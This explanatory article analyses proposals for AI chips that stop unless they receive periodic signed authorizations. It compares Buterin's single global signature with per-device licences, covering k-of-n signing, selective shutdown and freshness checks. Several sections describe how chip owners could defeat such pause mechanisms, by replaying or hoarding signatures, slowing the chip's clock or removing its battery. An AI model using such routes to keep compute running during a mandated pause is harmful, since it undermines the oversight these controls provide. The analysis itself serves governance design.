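# Non-discriminating global signatures for AI chips and whether they prevent selective shutdown

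## Chips that need a signature to keep running, and the proposal to use one signature for all

AI companies train and run their largest models in data centres, on thousands of specialised processors known as AI chips. Several researchers have proposed designing these chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a signed authorization from an outside body. A regulator or a group of governments could then slow AI development in an emergency by withholding the authorization. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why people propose controls on hardware: large training runs need physical sites that use so much power that outsiders can detect them, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and the amount of computing that goes into a model can be quantified, so a rule can refer to it.

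A global signature is one signed message per period that every compliant chip accepts as permission to run. It is meant to prevent whoever can stop chips from stopping a rival's while leaving their own running. The signers, the bodies whose keys produce the signature, can let all compliant chips run or none of them. A scheme is non-discriminating if nothing the signers issue or withhold makes some compliant chips run while others stop. No country or chipmaker is reported to have deployed such a scheme. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed one in January 2025. Most of the engineering work, before and since, concerns a different arrangement in which a regulator licenses chips one at a time.

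### Keys, signatures and firmware

Both arrangements use digital signatures. A signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The signer computes the signature, a short string, from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact message and came from the holder of the private key, but cannot feasibly use the public key to produce new signatures. The signer usually signs a hash of the message rather than the message itself. A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a standard function computes from a text of any length. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash.

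Suppose a factory writes a signer's public key into every chip it makes. On Monday the signer publishes the message "Week 12: run" with its signature. A chip in Texas hashes the message, checks the signature against the stored key, and runs for another week. A chip in Shenzhen that receives a copy does the same, because the check does not depend on which chip performs it. If an owner changes the message to "Week 13: run", the hash changes and the check fails. Now suppose the signer instead writes "Chip 4471: run for a week", and each chip compares the number in the message with its own. The cryptography is the same, but the message now works on only one chip, which makes it a per-device licence. The two schemes differ only in the wording of the message and in the acceptance rule, the logic in the chip that decides whether a message lets it keep running.

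That logic can sit in the chip's firmware or in its circuitry. Firmware is the low-level program that runs a chip's own functions, and the manufacturer can usually replace it with an update. Manufacturers also sign firmware, and a chip with a feature called secure boot will load only firmware that carries the manufacturer's valid signature. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes storing the regulator's public key in the firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes hardwiring the key into the chip's circuitry, so that nobody can misconfigure it after manufacture, by accident or on purpose.

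### Why the chip stops by default

The chip has to shut down when signatures stop arriving. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving. If the chip instead ran until it received a signed order to stop, its owner could keep it running by unplugging a network cable. Petrie explains that there is no reliable way to get an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, physically shielded by its owner and disconnected from the internet.

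In Petrie's hardware design, a circuit keeps a counter, or usage allowance, that starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the counter by a set amount, and each authorized operation lowers it by one. At zero, the circuit blocks the logic it controls. Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on each chip, each controlling a necessary function such as adding numbers or routing data. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 AI chip. The large number improves security because, to run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the ordinary logic next to them.

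Chips that stop by default can also stop when nobody has decided on a pause, for example if someone destroys every copy of the signing keys or cuts the line that delivers the licences. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several countries or regions, and issuing licences that last for days, long enough to restore contact or carry the licences in on a storage device. The length of the epoch, the period that an authorization covers, is therefore a compromise. With a weekly signature, owners have up to a week to repair a broken connection, but a deliberate pause can take up to a week to stop every chip.

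### Buterin's proposal

Buterin (2025) comes to the idea reluctantly. *d/acc* argues for speeding up defensive technologies, then considers what regulation Buterin would support in the least convenient world, where the risk from AI is high and superintelligence may be five years away. Buterin's first choice is legal liability, mainly for users and for companies that offer AI as a service. Buterin would turn to hardware controls only if something "more muscular" proved necessary. The goal would be to make it possible to cut the computing power available worldwide by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. Buterin thinks such a delay is worth much more than its length suggests, because one year of work in "wartime mode" can match a hundred years of complacency.

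Buterin describes the scheme in a single paragraph. Makers of industrial-scale AI hardware, but not of consumer devices, would fit it with a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives all three required signatures each week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. They would be device-independent, so the same signatures would work on every machine. The chip could also require a cryptographic proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, a ledger open to everyone, which affects whether the signers could authorize one party in secret. Buterin concludes that the signers could not, in practice, let a single machine run unless they let every other machine run too.

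The three-out-of-three requirement is the strictest form of a k-of-n rule, under which a message counts once at least k of n named signers have signed it. Any one of the three bodies can therefore stop all the chips, for good reasons or bad, and Buterin does not discuss this veto. A two-out-of-three rule would remove it but would let two signers overrule a third that had seen a danger. The figure of 90 to 99 percent presumably describes coverage, since a signature that works on every chip or none cannot cut computing power by a chosen fraction. Industrial hardware would stop, and the remaining 1 to 10 percent would be hardware that never needed the signature. Buterin counts that remainder as an advantage because leaving it alone avoids a "dystopian" effort to put kill switches in laptops or force harsh measures on small countries. Buterin also thinks the nuisance of going online every week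 for a signature would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

Buterin wants to treat everyone alike partly because he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He observes that a safety rule passed by a government will by default exempt that government's own military and the companies close to it. A law that orders a shutdown can acquire exceptions one after another, whereas a rule built into the hardware makes it difficult to exempt particular users, and random inspections could confirm that the rule is there. This is a good argument against exemptions added later, but a weaker one against exemptions made at the factory, because an army whose chips never contained the trusted component doesn't need a special signature.

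Buterin also argues that if limits are needed, "it seems better to limit everyone on an equal footing", and to do the hard work of organizing that cooperatively. Governments already regulate AI hardware through export controls, which in his words have a "we trust our side, but not the other side" philosophy. The essay's example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI who has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then, as Buterin puts it, essentially force China to sign a protocol limiting its machines. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. The rest of the essay likewise asks for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that the good side is in charge.

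Buterin calls both liability and the hardware pause flawed stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

In December 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. Basu (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*, reports that Buterin replied on X that it would be better to prepare an emergency "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent if the risks became more acute. Buterin also wanted the debate to distinguish huge data centres from small or decentralized systems. ChainCatcher's summary of the post, *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), also emphasizes the pause button and the decentralization of computing power. The 90 to 99 percent figure and the special treatment of small hardware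 carried over from January. Basu does not mention signatures or who would hold the keys.

In late 2026, Buterin still distrusted plans that depend on one good side. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attacks a strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander had defended, in which safety-minded companies build the most powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin considers this the same in practice as an openly nationalist race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he would instead spread defensive AI tools widely, and possibly create a "transparent sandbox" that physically splits a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, between jurisdictions. As with the three signatures, no single organization could then act alone, though the sandbox divides the model rather than the permission to run chips.

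### Licences for one chip at a time

The licensing work grew out of the same export controls that Buterin contrasts with his proposal. US rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and officials asked for technical ways to support them. Aarne et al. and Kulp et al. proposed what they called offline licensing, and in April 2024 Petrie worked out the simplest version that a firmware update could deliver.

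A licence in this design is a small file, signed by the regulator, that names one chip, grants it a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor) and carries a serial number. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names it, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before. It then stores the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and runs until they are used up. Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a chip of this kind. That is close to the weekly interval in Buterin's proposal.

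The two proposals differ on the identity check. Petrie lists the use of one licence on multiple chips among the attacks that the firmware design must withstand, because without a device identity that is hard to alter, one licence could unlock thousands of machines. A global signature is supposed to do exactly that. Petrie needs to prevent it because the regulator is meant to tell owners apart. If an inspection found that chips had gone missing, the regulator would stop issuing licences for those chips. It could also delay licences more broadly after the discovery of a dangerous capability. A regulator with per-device licences can therefore do everything that the holders of a global signature can, and can also choose whose chips to stop.

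Petrie's 2025 hardware design ties permission to the device even more closely. Each of the small circuits on a chip generates its own nonce, a random number, and accepts only a licence issued for that nonce, so old licences can't be reused. With Petrie's illustrative figures of a million chips, a thousand circuits per chip and two licences per circuit per day, the design would need two billion licences a day, whereas Buterin's scheme would need three signatures a week for the whole world. Petrie's design lets several parties hold the signing power jointly, which makes it harder for one of them to misuse it, but a licence they sign together can still be for a single chip. Petrie leaves open who should decide, mentioning domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement.

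Other papers treat selectivity as the purpose of the mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as "temporary passwords" that unlock a set amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. It recommends them for exports to countries where chips are likely to be stolen or resold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) even shares Buterin's phrase, calling its plan a "Compute Pause Button" that aims to stop all training runs above a certain size. Under its licensing scheme, a national regulator or treaty body sets a computing quota for each chip and renews it, perhaps automatically in normal times. The regulator or treaty body can refuse renewal if a chip moves to a prohibited jurisdiction, has links to a disallowed actor or comes under new export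 controls.

"Pause button" now refers both to per-device licences, which allow selective shutdown, and to a global signature, which is meant to stop every chip or none. If one country breaks an agreement, a regulator with per-device licences can shut off only that country's chips. It can also make smuggled chips worthless. The holders of a global signature can respond to a violation only by also stopping the parties that kept the agreement. However, states may never accept selective shutdown. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because concentrated authority to switch off chips would give its holders geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable. A global signature weakens that objection if it really works on every chip or none.

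### How mature the hardware was in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Ansari put hardware off-switches of the kind Petrie designed under "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Joint cryptographic control of training runs by several parties got the lower rating of "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype, and the open questions include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories and what should happen when one of them fails to respond. Under a three-out-of-three rule, one unresponsive signer would halt every compliant chip. Ansari did not rate a global signature itself, but it would need both an off-switch and a joint signing arrangement, so it can hardly be more mature than the less mature of the two.

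Some of the required technology is already in commercial use. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite "Intel On Demand", which Intel uses to activate features of its Xeon processors remotely after sale. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on its chips in 2021, and Petrie judged that offline licensing would probably be simpler because it does not have to distinguish between kinds of workload. From Nvidia's documentation, it appeared to Petrie that the H100 already had the necessary security features, and Petrie estimated that a firmware version could be in use within 12 months. The firmware version would be weak against an owner with good equipment and physical possession of the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate its resistance to tampering as low and expect more resistant designs to take several years.

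Ansari repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and then four more years to become sufficiently widespread. If chipmakers had begun in April 2026, the mechanisms would reach that point between late 2031 and spring 2034. Buterin designed the scheme for an emergency that might come within five years of January 2025. In the meantime, data centres would still be using older chips without the switch, which would keep running whether or not anybody signed.

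## What it means for an authorization to be non-discriminating

Buterin reasons that authorization would be all-or-nothing because the weekly signatures are device-independent. That inference holds only if every chip also treats the signatures the same way and every owner can get them.

Buterin had described a more general property in a 2020 essay on the website Nakamoto. He called a mechanism credibly neutral if anyone can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against specific people. Kleros, a decentralized system for resolving disputes, lists four rules from the essay: don't write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism, make its code open and its execution publicly verifiable, keep it simple, and don't change it too often. Applying these rules takes judgement, but a calculation determines whether a chip runs or stops, so non-discrimination can be defined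 exactly for chips.

### The acceptance rule as a function

An acceptance rule takes two inputs, a message and the chip's own state, and returns "run" or "stop". The state is everything that the chip stores or can measure: the current week, the signers' public keys, its serial number and model, its firmware version, its location, the messages it has accepted before, and the job it is working on. Write the rule as f(m, s), where m is the message and s is the state. The rule is non-discriminating if, for every message m and any two compliant chips in the same epoch, with states s₁ and s₂,

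f(m, s₁) = f(m, s₂).

The epoch is therefore the only part of its state that may affect a chip's answer.

"Every message" includes messages that the signers have promised never to send, because the definition is about what signers are able to do. Suppose that chips accept both "Week 12: run" and "Chip 4471: run for a week". Signers who send only the general message treat everyone alike, but they could start sending the specific one tomorrow. Receiving nothing counts as receiving an empty message, and every compliant chip must respond to it by stopping when its current period ends.

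A rule can break the condition on state without referring to anyone's identity. Petrie's firmware design requires each serial number to be higher than the last. If chips applied that test to global signatures, the signers could give one firm a valid signature numbered 1,000,000. The firm's chips would run that week and then reject numbers 13, 14 and 15, which would work everywhere else. A careful owner would notice the odd number and not load it, but the rule still fails the definition because chips with different histories would respond differently to the same message.

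*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains pseudocode for a rule that is nearly non-discriminating. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed design in which an extra processor, sealed in with the AI chip, checks what the chip does. The pseudocode determines whether that processor should accept a firmware update, but it would also work for a weekly message. It hashes the text, then goes through the attached signatures one at a time, skipping any from a party not on its list of authorized signers or from a signer it has already counted. It checks the rest against the signers' public keys and accepts the text once it has counted k valid signatures. The only inputs are the text, the signatures, the list of signers and k. Because the inputs do not include the chip's serial number, owner or location, two chips with the same list and the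 same k always produce the same result for the same text and signatures.

### Counting the on-off patterns

One way to measure the signers' power is to count the patterns of running and stopped chips they can produce in one epoch. With per-device licences, each of N chips can be on or off independently, which gives 2^N patterns, or eight for three chips and 2^1,000,000 for the million chips in Petrie's illustration. If each of B production batches has its own key for checking signatures, the signers can switch only whole batches, which gives 2^B patterns, or 1,024 for ten batches. A global signature allows only two patterns, all on or all off.

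Designers may add patterns for reasons unrelated to selective shutdown. Petrie recommends using different authorization keys for different batches so that a thief who steals one key can unlock only part of the world's chips. This also lets the signers withhold authorization from one batch.

The number of possible shutdown patterns measures how finely the signers can choose which chips to stop, but not whether they can single out a particular rival. Two batches allow only four patterns, but if one batch went entirely to one country, one of those patterns stops that country alone. Going from two patterns to four can therefore matter more than going from four to a thousand.

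### Message, acceptance rule and system

An authorization scheme can be non-discriminating in the wording of its messages, in the rule its chips use to accept them, or across the whole system of chips, owners and states. A scheme that is non-discriminating at one of these levels may still discriminate at the next.

A message is neutral if it names no chip, owner or country, as in "Week 12: run". Chips can still respond to it differently. A manufacturer could build some chips to accept it only after a location check, or store a different public key in the chips meant for one customer. Conversely, "Chip 4471: run" doesn't discriminate if no chip compares the number with its own, because then every chip accepts the message or every chip rejects it. Neutral wording is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an authorization to be non-discriminating. An inspector who wants to know whether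 the signers can discriminate has to examine the chips, because even a year of published messages would prove little.

Even if inspectors confirm that every compliant chip uses the same non-discriminating rule, a shutdown can still affect states unequally. One state may own capable chips that need no signature, or the signers may give a valid signature to only one party. And even if every chip stops, a country whose economy depends on AI will lose more than one that hardly uses it. Buterin's essay on *credible neutrality* allows for this last difficulty, since it says that a mechanism can treat people fairly only as far as the large differences in their capabilities and needs permit.

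These problems need different remedies. Engineers can settle the acceptance rule when they design the chip, but no acceptance rule can equalize the losses. The scheme also needs a way to make any signature that reaches one chip available to all the chips in time, and the relevant chips must be compliant to begin with.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) distinguishes rulesets, which would generally be the same for everyone, from discretionary mechanisms such as operating licences, which can target a particular device or actor. It points out that the people who set a common rule cannot easily exert arbitrary power over one actor. A global signature is unusual because it combines features of both. It is discretionary because the signers decide each week whether chips may run, but as with a common rule, they cannot choose whom the decision affects.

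### Requiring several signers is a different protection

Many proposals try to prevent abuse by requiring k of n parties to agree. Non-discrimination is a separate requirement that limits what those parties can agree on. Ansari compares multiparty control of training runs to the "two-person rule" for launching nuclear weapons, which prevents one officer from launching alone but doesn't restrict where the missiles go. Similarly, three governments that jointly sign per-device licences can agree to stop a fourth government's chips.

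If a chip needs signatures from k of n signers to run, n − k + 1 refusals will stop it, because fewer than k signers are then left. The number of signatures needed to run and the number of refusals needed to stop add up to n + 1, so making it harder for a few signers to stop chips makes it easier for a few to keep them running.

With per-device licences, a coalition that wants to stop a rival's chips and keep its own running without outside help needs at least k signers to authorize its own chips and at least n − k + 1 to block the rival's. Its minimum size is therefore the larger of these two numbers. The table assumes that everyone's chips comply and that a global signature issued to anyone reaches everyone.

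| Rule | Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Smallest coalition that can stop a rival and keep running: per-device licences | The same: global signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | None |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | None |

Majority voting is the most dangerous choice for per-device licences. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two signers can license their own chips and refuse the third's. Under a 3-of-3 rule, any one signer can stop any firm, but it needs the other two to keep its own chips running, and they can retaliate by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using such a "mutual veto" to keep the balance of power stable. They would expect states to use it rarely. The veto would be meant to give states that are behind in AI some leverage to make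 the leaders slow down or share technology.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss voting on changes to the rules that flexHEG chips enforce. They write that a state needs at least n − k votes to block a change, but the correct number is n − k + 1. Under a 2-of-3 rule, n − k is one, and a single refusal leaves two signatures, enough to pass the change. Their warning still holds with the corrected number. If a major state lacks the votes to block a change, the others could collude against it, so such states would probably insist on a veto.

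With a global signature, the number of required signatures, k, determines who can impose a pause but doesn't affect whether the signers can target anyone. Buterin's 3-of-3 rule lets any signer impose a pause by withholding a signature. Under a 1-of-3 rule, one signer could keep every chip running over the objections of the other two, which would make an unwanted shutdown very unlikely and a deliberate pause almost as unlikely.

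A general shutdown can also serve as a threat. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which all chips lock down unless a majority of three approvers extends the life of the current firmware. Two approvers could collude to withhold the extension and make demands of the third. The shutdown would also lock their own chips, but the threat could still work if the third had more to lose. Non-discrimination rules out stopping only the third party's chips, but not this kind of bargaining.

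### A licence that any one of several states can issue

Aarne and Petrie propose a different protection against selective shutdown. They acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips could give the governments in charge great power to pursue their own interests. To limit that power, they suggest that an operating licence from any one of a set of major states should be enough. No single state could then disable anyone's chips, because they would stop only if all of the states refused a licence.

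Suppose the United States, China and the European Union are the three signers. If the United States and China refused to license a French company, the EU could license it alone. A company in Brazil would need only one willing signer, and might well find one because the three are rivals. The arrangement needs no new cryptography, since it combines ordinary per-device licences with a 1-of-3 rule.

If all three signers collude, however, they can stop the Brazilian company's chips while continuing to license their own. With a global signature, they would have to shut down their own data centres as well, or find a way around the scheme. So 1-of-n licences protect the signers' own firms very well, but protect everyone else only while the signers disagree. A global signature protects outsiders even when the signers are unanimous, provided that the signers' own chips depend on it.

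A global signature relies on a refusal hurting the party that refuses, and this assumption can fail. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver that has found a way to circumvent the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign anything further and disable everyone else's. Under a 3-of-3 global signature, a single such signer could stop all its rivals and keep running, even though the message is neutral and the signer could not choose which rival to stop. Under 1-of-3 licences it could not do this, because the other two signers would go on licensing their own chips. A 1-of-n licence relies instead on at least one other signer being willing to help, which may be the safer assumption for a state that has a key of its own.

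The 1-of-n licence is much weaker as a pause button. If two of the three signers stop issuing licences and the third carries on, the two signers' chips stop and the third's keep running, unless the third chooses to license the others too. The third could also defect in secret. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar case, in which all approvers agree on stricter firmware but one signature is enough to extend the life of the old version. One approver could quietly sign an extension and keep using the old firmware in some of its data centres. Checking for this would be difficult. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that proving nobody issued a licence is technically harder than proving someone did, because the licence itself is proof that it was issued.

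A 1-of-3 licence would also do little to enforce export controls, since a chip smuggled out of one signer's territory could run on a licence from another. Governments that want to prevent abuse of an off-switch may accept that. The more serious drawback, for the emergency Buterin has in mind, is that any single signer could exempt itself from the pause.

### Three difficult cases

An authorization valid for only one chip model is discriminating, even if it names no owner or country and works on hundreds of thousands of chips. Suppose the signers publish "Model X: run for week 12", and each chip compares the model name with its own. A chip of model X accepts the message, but a chip of model Y rejects it. The same happens if the message reads only "Week 12: run" but each model has its own key for checking it.

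The failure matters in practice because targeting a model can amount to targeting a country. Aarne and Petrie warn that states with a controlling share of votes could pass a rule that throttles a type of chip, or a type of AI model, used mainly by one state. They see no clear way to ensure that common rules are fully neutral. A global signature avoids this problem by not letting a chip's type or current job affect whether it runs. The definition is also stricter than some everyday uses of "non-discriminating". Aarne and Petrie say that a region lock, which shuts a chip down outside permitted areas, does not let its operators discriminate among devices, but under the definition here it does discriminate, since location is part of a chip's state.

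Suppose the signers publish a single message for all chips worldwide that reads "Week 12: run, except chips 4471 and 4472". All the signers have approved it and anyone can read it, but the two listed chips stop when they find their serial numbers. Since the list can name any set of chips, the signers can produce all 2^N patterns of running and stopped chips. For a million chips, a list with one bit per chip would take up only 125 kilobytes. Sending every chip the same message therefore doesn't prevent selective shutdown if chips check it for their own serial numbers. A non-discriminating chip would accept only a fixed text with the current week filled in, so every such chip would reject a message with a list attached.

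An exclusion list would have legitimate uses. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government could hide chips in a secret data centre and claim to have lost them. If other states could verify that nobody was licensing the missing chips, genuine losses would cause less suspicion. Under a global signature, the missing chips would receive the same permission as all others and stop only in a general pause.

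A global signature can still allow selective shutdown if only one party receives it. Suppose the signers announce a pause, then privately give one company a valid message for week 12. Every compliant chip would accept the message, so the acceptance rule fully meets the definition, but only that company's chips keep running. If ten large owners depended on the signers for delivery, the signers could choose among 1,024 patterns of recipients, as many as ten batch keys would allow. The table shows no coalition able to stop a rival under a global signature because it assumes that every signature reaches everyone. Without that assumption, any k signers can produce the secret message, so under a 3-of-3 rule all three would have to take part.

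A secret global signature is riskier for its users than a secret per-device licence. A stolen licence for chip 4471 is useless to an outsider, but an outsider who obtains the company's copy of the week 12 signature can publish it, and every compliant chip that receives it can run for the rest of the week.

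## How a chip checks that a signature is current without identifying itself

A digital signature does not expire. If the signers publish "Week 12: run" and then begin a pause, the message will still pass the mathematical check in week 500. A chip that checked nothing else could keep running on that message throughout the pause, until the hardware wore out. Security engineers call the reuse of an old but valid message a replay, and they call a message fresh if it is recent enough to be accepted.

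During a pause, the chip's owner has a motive to replay an old signature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device. The owner can also cut the chip's power or store it for a year. The chip therefore has to detect an old signature using only its own circuits and the messages the owner chooses to deliver.

The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* addresses a similar problem for devices that prove to others what software they are running. It lists three ways to show that a message is recent: synchronized clocks, nonces and epoch identifiers. All three can prevent replays, but nonces also let the signers choose which chips to serve.

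### Answering a chip's random number

The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 relies on nonces. It has thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, and each generates a 128-bit nonce with a ring oscillator. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates with slightly unpredictable timing, and it needs only about 70 transistors. The chip collects the nonces and sends them to the signers, probably through the owner. The signers return a licence for each nonce, and each licence adds to one block's usage allowance.

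Petrie estimates that a new nonce has about a 10^-25 chance of matching one from an earlier licence, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. But the two billion licences a day in Petrie's example add up to only 3.65 trillion over five years, which makes the chance about ten times smaller.

The method needs no clock or permanent memory. After a power cut, the blocks request new licences. The chip also stores no secrets, because it needs only the signers' public key.

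A nonce contains no serial number, so the signers cannot tell from the nonce alone whose chip produced it. The reply is still a per-device licence, because no other block holds the same 128-bit number and the signature works only on the block that does. In the notation of the acceptance rule, the nonce is part of the chip's state s, and f(m, s₁) differs from f(m, s₂) for every licence m that the signers issue. The signers can answer any subset of the requests they receive. An owner could hide the origin of requests by sending them through an intermediary, but the signers could then refuse to answer anonymous requests.

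Petrie also describes blocks that don't use random numbers, because it is hard to verify that a generator is really random. Each block instead builds its nonce from a permanent block number and a count of the licences it has used. This prevents replays equally well, but every request openly identifies the device.

Nonces also require the chip to send data out. Petrie estimates about 10 kB per chip, which is the right order of magnitude for a thousand 16-byte nonces, and notes that this may worry operators of data centres with no connection to outside networks. For 100,000 chips, that is about 1 GB per round of renewals. An inspector could not easily tell whether it included stolen data, because well-encrypted data looks like random numbers.

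A chip doesn't need an outgoing channel to use a global signature if it can check by itself whether the signature is current. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests delivering licences through a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction. That would work for a weekly message sent to every chip, but a chip behind a data diode could never send a nonce.

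### Week numbers and saved permissions

The simplest one-way method is to number the messages and have the chip accept only a number higher than the last one it accepted, as in Petrie's firmware design. After accepting "Week 12: run", the chip will reject another message for week 12 or one for week 8.

*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft internet standard for this kind of message. A central service, called the Epoch Bell, can send the same marker to any number of receivers, whereas a nonce has to be unique to one exchange. The marker's arrival starts a new epoch for all the receivers, so they do not need their own clocks. One type of marker is a number that always rises, and receivers are supposed to keep track of the highest number they have accepted.

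The number must be stored in memory that the owner cannot return to an earlier state. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could save its contents in week 11 and restore them later. Petrie suggested in 2024 that the firmware version could use spare eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn once and never repair. A chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare, and burning one per week for five years would take 260. The 2025 hardware design would add new memory, and Petrie calculates that 2,000 one-time bits per block would cover daily licences for five years. Writing those bits requires a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to disconnect, so the block should not run until it has confirmed that the new number is in memory.

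Strictly speaking, a counter breaks the definition of non-discrimination, and signers could exploit it by giving one firm a signature with an enormous number. Designers can prevent this by having the chip accept only the next number in the sequence. A chip that has missed ten weeks must then load ten old signatures to catch up. If the signatures are public, its owner can do this without anyone's help, so the signers couldn't use the counter against a particular owner.

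Under this rule, a power cut can leave chips idle until the next signature is published. Suppose a data centre loads the week 12 signature on Monday and loses power on Tuesday. In Petrie's firmware design, the unused part of a licence is lost when the chip switches off, and keeping it would require rewritable memory that outsiders cannot alter. A regulator that issues per-device licences can issue another one, but under a weekly global signature the chips have already used the week 12 signature and would have to wait until the following Monday. Publishing a signature every day would shorten the wait to a day at most, but would use 1,825 one-time bits over five years, which just fits within the 2,000 in the hardware design.

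The more serious weakness is that owners can save signatures for later. Suppose a chip accepts the signature for week 12 and then goes into storage. The signers publish 26 more signatures, for weeks 13 to 38, and then declare a pause. A chip that has worked throughout has used all of them and stops at the end of week 38, but the stored chip's counter is still at 12. Its owner has kept copies of the 26 signatures and loads one each week, so the chip runs for the first half-year of the pause.

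A better counter cannot detect that messages are arriving late. Suppose one chip receives the messages for weeks 13 to 38 as they come out, and an identical chip receives the same messages in the same order half a year late. Without a clock or a way to send a question to the outside world, the second chip will be in the same internal state as the first was, so it will run if the first did.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes in a footnote that licences timed by a chip's cycle counter have the same problem. An operator could secretly leave the chip unused "to save up usage time", so the paper suggests requiring usage reports. Petrie similarly proposes that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. Both remedies work only if the regulator can refuse the next licence to a chip whose owner has been hoarding, which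 the signers of a global signature can't do.

Chips with Petrie's security blocks could also accumulate several licences by staying switched on but idle, because only work reduces a block's allowance. This is easier to control, since the signers can ration the licences they issue and the whole allowance is lost if the chip loses power.

Each week of permission that an owner saves is a week the chip sat idle, so hoarding delays computing until the pause without adding to the total. It is also expensive, because chips become outdated. *Technical Options* cites an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. But computing is worth much more when rivals have none. A government that held one of three required keys and planned to withhold its signature in six months could quietly tell its own companies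 to put a fifth of their chips in storage. When it stopped signing, those chips would run for another half a year after everyone else's had stopped. A global signature deters a government from refusing to sign only because its own chips stop too, and saved permissions would remove much of that deterrent.

New chips offer an easier way to reuse old signatures. If every chip left the factory with its counter at zero, a chip made in the scheme's fourth year could run on about three years of old signatures. The manufacturer would have to set each counter to the current week before shipping, and inspectors would want to check that it did.

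### A clock inside the chip

A trusted clock solves the storage problem. The signed message gives a start and an end date, and the chip runs only while its own clock is between them. A chip will reject a signature for week 13 in week 39, even if it has never received that signature before. The same signature works any number of times during its week, so a data centre can restart after a power cut without waiting for the next signature. Two chips whose clocks agree always give the same result for the same message, as the definition of non-discrimination requires.

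*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists accurate timekeeping among its design goals and offers a secure real-time clock as the alternative to a cycle counter. The clock would need a battery or other independent power supply to keep running while the chip is off. The report proposes a battery to keep an enclosure's tamper sensors working during a power cut, and the same battery could presumably run the clock. Someone trustworthy would also have to set the clock at the factory.

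Ordinary clock inaccuracy hardly matters with a weekly epoch. According to *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), if a clock's rate is wrong by at most φ, its error grows by at most φ × d over d seconds. A poor clock that gained or lost 100 parts per million would be off by about four and a half hours after five years. The signers could allow for this by making consecutive signatures overlap by a day.

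Deliberate interference is much more dangerous. An owner who slowed a chip's clock to one percent of its normal speed could make one week on the chip last almost two years, which is about the longest pause Buterin has in mind. The clock therefore needs the same physical protection as the switch. Petrie observes that AI chips probably have several hardware clocks and could compare them to detect tampering. For example, a chip could block work if its processor had completed more cycles than were possible in the time recorded by the clock used to check signatures.

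When the battery dies or the owner removes it, the chip no longer has a reliable date. It could shut down permanently, but then a flat battery would make an expensive chip useless. It could let the owner enter the date, but during a pause the owner would enter one from before the pause. It could take the date from the last signature it accepted, but if that reset the clock to the beginning of the signature's week, the owner could cut the power before each week ended and keep using the same signature indefinitely.

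A safer rule combines the clock with a counter. The chip stores in permanent memory the number of the last week whose signature it accepted, and after losing the time it starts only with a signature from a later week. An owner whose chips were in use right up to the pause gains nothing by cutting the power, because no later signature exists. But if a chip was in storage before the pause, its owner can save the signatures it missed, destroy its clock, and use them during the pause. To prevent this, the chip has to get the correct date from outside.

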